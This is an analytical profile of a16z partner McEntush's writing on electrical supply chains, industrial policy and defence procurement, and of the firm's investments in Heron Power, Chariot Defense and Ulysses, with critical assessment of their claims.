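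In *Everything is Computer*, McEntush (2026) argues that most modern machines are variations on the smartphone. Electric cars, drones and phones all combine batteries, sensors, processors and software, and they share many small parts. Phone makers buy so many of these parts that the parts get cheaper and better for everyone. The motion sensors that rotate a phone's screen now steady drones, and batteries refined for phones made electric cars practical.

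McEntush uses the term "modular middle" for the suppliers between cheap parts and the finished product, which turn standard components into tested subsystems. A silicon carbide switch is cheap, but building switches into an inverter that can drive a car without overheating takes skill. Makers of petrol cars also had specialist suppliers, such as Bosch and ZF, but those suppliers designed their subsystems almost entirely for vehicles, so they never shared in the enormous volumes of consumer electronics.

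McEntush uses this to explain how Xiaomi, a Chinese phone company, came to sell a $40,000 electric saloon that he compares to a Porsche. He thinks Xiaomi needed little beyond its existing knowledge of batteries, sensors, cooling and mass production to build a car. Smith had given much the same explanation in September. Neither mentions that Apple, which knows phones at least as well as Xiaomi does, abandoned its own car project in 2024 after about a decade. Xiaomi buys its car batteries from CATL and BYD, which suggests that nearby suppliers mattered as much as experience with phones. That supports the modular middle but weakens the claim that a car is a "smartphone with wheels".

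Drones and electric cars also differ in power. A reader replying to the September essay on Noahpinion pointed out that the biggest drones draw a few kilowatts at up to 50 volts, while a fast electric car can draw nearly a megawatt at 800 volts. The reader considers working with that much power a different skill. If so, a country could be good at drone electronics and still struggle with cars.

McEntush says America helped create in China the kind of suppliers it now lacks at home. Apple spent billions training manufacturers and developing production methods there. Tesla opened its Shanghai plant with help from Li Qiang, then the city's top official. Tesla's demands for quality and speed led local companies such as CATL to improve. The same suppliers now give China an advantage in military drones and radios. American start-ups struggle to find suppliers that will build prototypes with them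 and then expand production as they grow.

### Should one company own every stage?

In May 2025, McEntush cited SpaceX as a model for mining companies because it launched payloads instead of selling engines to other rocket makers. In January 2026, he warned against "deep vertical integration in the style of BYD or SpaceX".

Differences between the industries explain much of this. A refinery suits a particular kind of ore, so once it is running, the mine that feeds it can demand a higher price and the refinery can threaten to stop buying, a conflict that a single owner avoids. A battery cell has thousands of possible buyers, and its maker keeps costs down by supplying many of them. A drone company that made its own cells would lose that advantage of scale. In both cases, McEntush seems to think a company should own a stage only if the market can't supply it. In January he wrote that SpaceX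 itself follows this rule and buys many of its chips from outside companies.

The May essay also gives reasons to integrate that don't depend on missing suppliers. A refinery beside its mine recovers more metal, and owning it protects the mining company against competitors, so the company would have reason to keep refining even if independent American refineries existed. Similar reasons could justify a carmaker making its own batteries, as BYD does, and in August McEntush credited BYD's success to its expertise in every layer. In January he objected that integration makes young companies slower and less focused. That is a good reason for a start-up to avoid it, but a weaker one for a large manufacturer.

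McCormick and D'Amico write that America will need to "vertically integrate", meaning that the country should be able to make every part of the stack. McEntush wants that too, but with the work spread across many companies.

### Subsidies, trade and cost

In the two 2025 essays, McEntush asks the government for grants, loan guarantees, tax credits, long-term purchase contracts, guaranteed minimum prices and faster permits. In January 2026 he added that "lax subsidies" could entrench incumbents, and that aid that rewards companies for their presence instead of their performance would leave American firms too weak to face Asian competition.

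The two positions are compatible if the aid depends on results, but he doesn't say how officials should measure them. His proposals tie aid to results to different degrees. A purchase contract usually pays only for metal that the company delivers. A minimum price lets a company keep whatever it saves by cutting costs, but makes it much less likely to close if it fails to cut them. The government pays a grant before anyone knows whether the plant works, so a grant comes closest to rewarding presence. a16z also stands to gain from most of these measures through companies such as Mariana. McEntush and Price-Wright say that Ganfeng's edge came from technology, not from capital or "government alignment", so Ganfeng is an odd model to use in arguing for state support.

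Smith argues that military needs already determine which industries a government should support, because modern armies require drones, and drones require batteries, motors, power electronics and chips. This is his reply to economists' long-standing objection that governments are bad at picking winners. The argument justifies some domestic production but doesn't show how much is needed, and the armed forces could also stockpile parts, an option McEntush doesn't discuss. McEntush's emphasis on scale partly addresses the question of how much, since a factory that serves only the military would be too small to match Chinese costs and would need civilian customers as well.

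The theory of comparative advantage raises a broader doubt. A country usually gains by concentrating on what it does relatively well and buying the rest, and America does well at design. Krugman (2025) asked a related question in *Tech and the Wealth of Nations*, whether every country needs a Silicon Valley. McEntush answers that a country that makes all the important modules will soon learn to make the finished product, and that research eventually follows the factories because engineers improve designs by manufacturing them. Xiaomi's example supports his argument, but Apple is a counterexample, since it has relied on Asian factories for the iPhone since 2007 and remains the world's most profitable phone company.

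He concedes that America may never match Shenzhen's density of cheap suppliers. He proposes a network of highly automated factories in different places, linked by software, but doesn't estimate how much more their products would cost. The notes to his colleagues' May 2026 podcast, *Energy, Minerals, and the Physical Stack Behind AI* (Caldwell, Baglino and Price-Wright, 2026), put more weight on having suppliers close together than on labour costs. If that is right, automation will help less than he hopes, because it saves labour without bringing suppliers closer.

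Trade could keep the cost down in the meantime. Carnegie Mellon University has published a warning that a blanket restriction on Chinese-made grid components would stifle the industrial expansion the United States needs. McEntush doesn't propose one, and he wants allies such as Korea and Japan to share in refining and battery production. But he wants the suppliers for the modular middle to be in the United States, even though he praises Samsung, LG and Panasonic for the skills he says America lacks. He never explains why buying from them would be too risky. The closest he comes is suggesting that America invite foreign firms to build factories there and learn from them, as China did with Tesla.

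## Investments, defence writing and present role, from late 2025

Between his two essays on the electrical industries, McEntush wrote *Be the Navy, Not Pirates* (McEntush, 2025), a short piece of advice for founders. He compares a young start-up to a pirate crew, which relies on instinct and luck, and argues that it must become a navy to last. He advises founders to write down early how the company makes decisions, so that staff can act without asking permission. He also tells them to give command to people with good judgment, whatever their seniority, and to keep checking the results in person. His main example is SpaceX, where "question every requirement" is a standing rule and in-house software tracks every part. McEntush concedes that any rule meant to preserve speed eventually slows a company down, so leaders also have to know when to rewrite the rules, but he doesn't explain how they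 would know.

### Heron Power and the solid-state transformer

In February 2026 McEntush and Erin Price-Wright announced a16z's investment in Heron Power, which is trying to replace the conventional transformer, a device that has changed little in a century. A conventional transformer has two coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil makes the core's magnetic field rise and fall, which produces a voltage in the second coil. If the second coil has a tenth as many turns as the first, it produces a tenth of the voltage.

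This works only with alternating current. Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, and computer chips run on it. A solar farm therefore needs both a transformer and an inverter, which turns direct current into alternating current. A data centre needs a rectifier to turn alternating current back into direct current.

A solid-state transformer can do all these jobs in one unit. Semiconductor switches chop the incoming power into pulses thousands of times a second. A small magnetic core passes the pulses to a second circuit at a different voltage, and more switches shape the output. The core can be small because it carries little energy in each cycle at such a high frequency.

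Price-Wright and McEntush somewhat exaggerate the contrast between conventional and solid-state transformers. They write that conventional transformers can't respond to changing conditions or be monitored in real time, but utilities fit sensors to many large transformers, and some units can adjust their voltage in steps while running. A solid-state transformer reacts much faster and controls the flow of power more precisely. Price-Wright and McEntush value this because it would help coordinate the many small devices of the "smart grid" McEntush described in 2024.

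Their other reason for investing is Heron's founder, Drew Baglino, who they say has built several large American factories. Latitude Media reports that he left Tesla in April 2024 after 18 years and started Heron a year later with an early round of $38 million. St. John reports in *Heron Power raises $140M to modernize electrical transformers* that the second round, in February 2026, raised $140 million from investors including a16z's American Dynamism fund and Bill Gates's climate investment firm, Breakthrough Energy Ventures.

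Price-Wright and McEntush present the investment as a way to repair the public grid, but Heron isn't selling to utilities yet. St. John reports that its first customers will be solar farms, battery farms and data centres, and that Baglino plans to approach utilities once the device has been shown to work there. Until then the public grid benefits indirectly, because a solar farm that buys from Heron leaves a conventional transformer available for another buyer.

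Utilities have reasons to wait. Over the past decade, high costs and technical problems limited wider use of such electronics, and companies that built them for local grids closed or were absorbed by larger firms. Idaho National Laboratory's *Solid State Transformers* says the devices still cost more to buy and install than conventional equipment, mainly because of the price of silicon carbide switches and medium-voltage packaging. Baglino says Heron charges no premium, though this is only a supplier's claim about its own prices. The two statements may be compatible, since he is comparing Heron's price with that of a whole container of equipment (transformer, inverter and protective gear), and the laboratory agrees that replacing several devices at once can save money at some sites.

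An independent test in August 2026 gave the technology some support. North Carolina State University had built a one-megawatt prototype, which the Electric Power Research Institute and the New York Power Authority then tried out under realistic utility conditions. The prototype was about 98 per cent efficient, compared with 96 per cent for a conventional transformer and rectifier together, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*. NC State reported that its lead researcher called this the first independently verified test of a megawatt-scale unit on a live local power line.

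The result halves the losses for a data centre, which needs direct current anyway. It doesn't show the same gain for a neighbourhood substation, where a conventional transformer needs no rectifier and usually wastes only about 1 per cent. Solid-state devices also can't yet replace the largest transformers on long-distance lines. They have many more parts that can fail, and engineers have little long-term field data on large units. Baglino told Latitude Media that Heron designs its transformers to last 20 years, which is shorter than the 33-year design life of the ageing transformers McEntush complained about in 2025.

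Heron's product doesn't need the special steel whose shortage is delaying conventional transformers. It uses the same kinds of chips as electric cars, and some of these contain gallium, which leaves Heron open to the risk McEntush had raised over Chinese supply of the metal.

In August 2026, Heron chose a former warehouse in Morgan Hill, California, for its first factory. It will spend more than $100 million there and start commercial production in late 2027, according to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *Startup Heron Power to build 40GW power conversion manufacturing facility in California*. The factory's stated capacity is 40 gigawatts a year, or up to 10,000 units, although 10,000 of Heron's five-megawatt units would come to 50 gigawatts. The first year's output will be small. In February the company expected to make hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027, and 400 megawatts would be only 1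 per cent of the factory's yearly capacity.

Baglino also spoke of 50 gigawatts of orders, but from "prospective customers", so they may not be binding. By February Heron had named two early customers, the clean-energy developer Intersect Power and the data-centre developer Crusoe. Colthorpe (2026), in *US power conversion manufacturers in spotlight*, reported that the energy company RWE agreed in September to pilot the product. The pilot should be more informative than the order book, because it will produce operating data. The same article describes a competitor, the Spanish company Power Electronics, which has begun building a Houston factory that is also meant to reach 40 gigawatts a year. American restrictions on foreign-made inverters won't protect Heron from that factory, though they may protect it from imports.

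### Chariot Defense and Ulysses

A week after the Heron announcement, Price-Wright and McEntush (2026) applied a similar argument to the armed forces in *Investing in Chariot Defense*. They describe a morning exercise at Fort Bragg in which a radar operator spots a possible contact. Within a minute, soldiers start charging a drone, switch on a jammer and turn up the radar. The generator can't handle the surge in demand and the radar picture freezes, although there is plenty of fuel beside the vehicle.

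A military generator big enough for peak demand is loud, hot and easy to detect, and it burns a lot of fuel. A smaller one fails when soldiers need the most power. Batteries handle surges well but run down. Chariot's mobile units combine high-voltage batteries, power electronics and software that controls which equipment gets power first.

Chariot's system is best suited to short peaks in demand. If a 5-kilowatt generator has to meet a 20-kilowatt load for one minute, the battery supplies only a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, about as much as a few laptop batteries hold. If the load lasts an hour, the battery has to supply 15 kilowatt-hours, so the unit needs either a heavy battery or a bigger generator. Price-Wright and McEntush give no measurements of the fuel or weight the system saves.

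They give other reasons for investing: many units buy batteries, often Chinese-made, from shops such as Home Depot because they can't easily get anything else, and Chariot's founder, Adam Warmoth, spends much of his time in the field with soldiers. They add that this is "not a climate play", and expect diesel and jet fuel to remain essential for decades. In 2023 McEntush had looked to microreactors to replace some of the diesel at remote bases, whereas Chariot tries to make better use of the diesel.

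a16z led the $34 million round, which brought Chariot's total funding to $41 million, according to Chowdhry (2026), in *Chariot Defense*. The company had recently won Army contracts. Another venture firm, General Catalyst, had led its first round in July 2025.

Ulysses, the third company, makes small uncrewed underwater vehicles. Its founders first built drones in Ireland, then automated seagrass planting, which divers did with shovels. In *Investing in Ulysses*, Price-Wright and McEntush (2026) argue that price-sensitive civilian customers forced the company to make a cheap and adaptable machine, which then attracted the military. Users can add a battery for range or a propeller for speed, and remove whatever a mission doesn't need. Price-Wright and McEntush see a military use for such machines as undersea cables and narrow straits become more contested.

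Price-Wright and McEntush contrast this with a Virginia-class submarine, which costs several billion dollars and carries more than 130 people. Doolpa's *Ulysses Raises $38M Series A Led by Andreessen Horowitz* (2026), an article on a minor technology site, prices Ulysses' Mako vehicle at $50,000. At that price, $3 billion would buy 60,000 of them, but they couldn't launch cruise missiles or patrol for months. A comparison with other uncrewed vehicles would be more informative, but the announcement gives no figures for one, only the statement that the company "aims to outperform" the big defence contractors at a fraction of the cost.

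Ulysses' standard ports and interchangeable parts fit McEntush's January advice to buy tested parts from specialist suppliers. The company's "vertically integrated manufacturing facility", which the announcement presents as a strength, fits that advice less well. However, a company may have to make its own parts if the suppliers McEntush wants don't exist yet.

Doolpa reports that Ulysses raised $38 million in a round led by a16z, after an earlier $8 million, and has more than $5 million in revenue from customers including the US Navy and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation. In its May 2026 slides, Ulysses (2026) puts its total funding slightly higher, at $48 million, and says it has 20 full-time employees and has run dozens of missions.

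None of the three announcements names the partner who led the deal. Price-Wright, who outranks McEntush, signed all three and the one for Mariana Minerals, and she spoke for a16z in Chariot's press release. The a16z podcast *The Missing Power Layer of Modern Warfare* (2026), with Warmoth and the Army's chief technology officer, also features her and not McEntush. He probably helped find and assess these companies, but there is no public evidence that he led any of the investments. His connection with SpaceX and Anduril is looser still, as a16z owns shares in both and he has written about them.

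He did join Price-Wright and their colleague Erik Torenberg for another 2026 podcast, *Three Startups Reinventing Critical Infrastructure*. Their guests were Turner Caldwell of Mariana, Will O'Brien of Ulysses and Doug Bernauer of Radiant, the microreactor company.

### How to sell to the Pentagon

Companies like Chariot and Ulysses have to sell to the Department of Defense. McEntush and Leila Hay wrote a guide to doing so in March 2025. The revised version, *DoW Contracting for Startups 101* (McEntush, Hay and Oliver, 2026), uses the Trump administration's name for the department, the Department of War. It warns founders that a good product and a first contract aren't enough, because the armed forces can buy in quantity only when the product has a place in the budget.

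Getting that place takes years. Each service puts its requests into a rolling five-year plan, the Pentagon revises them, and Congress then has to pass one bill to set policy and another to provide the money. If the spending bill is late, the government usually runs on a temporary measure that restricts new projects. This has happened in every budget cycle of the last five years, typically for two or three months.

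A start-up usually enters through the research budget. The guide describes a series of small-business awards, with extra funds that only the Air Force offers.

| Award | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | $50,000 to $225,000 | feasibility study |
| Phase II | $750,000 to $1.5 million | prototype |
| Tactical Funding Increase (Air Force) | $375,000 to $1.7 million | smaller step towards wider use |
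| Strategic Funding Increase (Air Force) | $3 million to $15 million | larger, long-term project |
| Phase III | no standard amount | purchase without competitive bidding |

The Air Force increases require matching money from a military office or private investors. A company that won the largest Phase I, Phase II and strategic awards would receive about $16.7 million, roughly half of what Chariot raised in one round. Companies need funding for the years between a prototype and a large order, known in the industry as the "Valley of Death", and venture investors are an obvious source.

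Start-ups can also use "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many of the usual purchasing rules, or work as subcontractors to large firms such as Lockheed Martin. Subcontracting gives them access to established programmes, but usually with lower margins and less control. Whichever route they choose, McEntush and colleagues advise them to find a sponsor among the officials who run purchasing programmes, meet the security rules early and talk to Congress. The individual military services matter most because they control over 75 per cent of research money.

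The guide's two main success stories are Anduril, which proved its surveillance towers with the border agency, and Palantir, which won an Army contract for a targeting system against the established contractor RTX. They show that the route exists, but a founder would learn more about the odds if the guide also counted the companies that tried and failed. The guide says it is too early to judge the effect of the purchasing reforms of late 2025. A contractor interviewed in Inc.'s *The Pentagon Wants Innovation* agreed that changes were under way, but said of small firms like his, "We have yet to see that trickle down to us."

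### Ports and power for drones

McEntush wrote his next essay with John Aguillard, and a16z published it between late April and August 2026. *Keeping the Drone Swarm Alive* argues that the Pentagon is paying for drones and uncrewed ships without paying for the ports, fuel, spare parts and repairs that keep them working. Uncrewed machines still need people to support them, and a single MQ-9 drone in Iraq or Afghanistan needed more than 180.

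The Pentagon requested $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group for the 2027 financial year, 240 times as much as the year before, which implies an earlier figure of about $225 million. The Navy expects to spend about $4.3 billion on 21 uncrewed vessels, but the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, has warned that this excludes other costs over the vessels' lives. The essay cites the auditor's finding that upkeep makes up 70 per cent of a platform's lifetime cost. If that held for these vessels, their upkeep would cost another $10 billion.

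The Navy's vessels, at about $205 million each, are also too expensive to treat as disposable. McEntush and Aguillard argue that even cheap drones stop being expendable if replacements arrive slowly, because commanders will hoard them. The point applies less to one-way attack drones, which don't return for repair, although people still have to store, charge and launch them.

The essay proposes chains of ports and airbases where machines refuel, reload and launch other machines, with power and equipment packed in shipping containers. Parts of this already work. The uncrewed ship *Defiant* has demonstrated automated refuelling at sea, and *Sea Hunter* has sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back with no crew aboard except during brief visits to check its engines.

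McEntush and Aguillard ask Congress and the Pentagon to:

- build a few trial bases in the Indo-Pacific by a fixed date, and measure how many machines each person can return to service per day;
- make every large drone programme state what bases and staff it needs, with separate money to test automated support;
- hold realistic exercises, accept the loss of some drones and quickly field whatever works;
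- give industry spending commitments that last beyond one budget.

McEntush and Aguillard don't estimate the cost. They also quote a finding that weakens their case: when the Navy automated work on crewed ships, the systems failed, maintenance costs rose sharply and the Navy had to put sailors back. An automated port could fail in the same way, with nobody nearby to fix it. They reply that there won't be enough people to carry fuel and ammunition across the Pacific by hand. The small trial bases are a sensible response to both problems, since a failure there would cost much less than one across a whole fleet. a16z would benefit from the spending because it invests in drone makers and in Chariot, whose product could help power such bases.

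### Role in December 2026

In early December 2026 a16z still listed McEntush as an investing partner, the title it had given him in August. His team's page now listed only two general partners, Katherine Boyle and Connor Love. It omitted David Ulevitch, who had led the practice, and Price-Wright. The page gave no reason, and their absence from it is weak evidence that either has left. If Price-Wright has moved to other work, McEntush has lost the general partner who signed all four of his investment announcements since mid-2025.

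Love, who joined in July, invests in defence, space, manufacturing and autonomous systems. Ulevitch wrote that founders praised Love for understanding their businesses better than their other investors did. He gives the team a general partner with military experience to invest in the kind of defence company McEntush has been writing about, but a16z hasn't said which investing partners will work with him.

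The Machine Age Fund may affect McEntush's work more. a16z announced it on 28 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (2026). The $1.1 billion fund is almost as large as the latest American Dynamism fund and covers chips, data centres, robots and the electrical equipment that supports them. a16z expects a single rack of AI computers to draw one megawatt within three years, up from between 100 and 250 kilowatts, which would increase demand for products like Heron's.

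Much of this is the electrical machinery that McEntush has written about since 2025, so a company like Heron could now seek money from either fund. The announcement says that Ulevitch and Price-Wright lead many of the firm's hardware and manufacturing investments through American Dynamism. It doesn't mention McEntush or say how the two funds will divide investments in this field.
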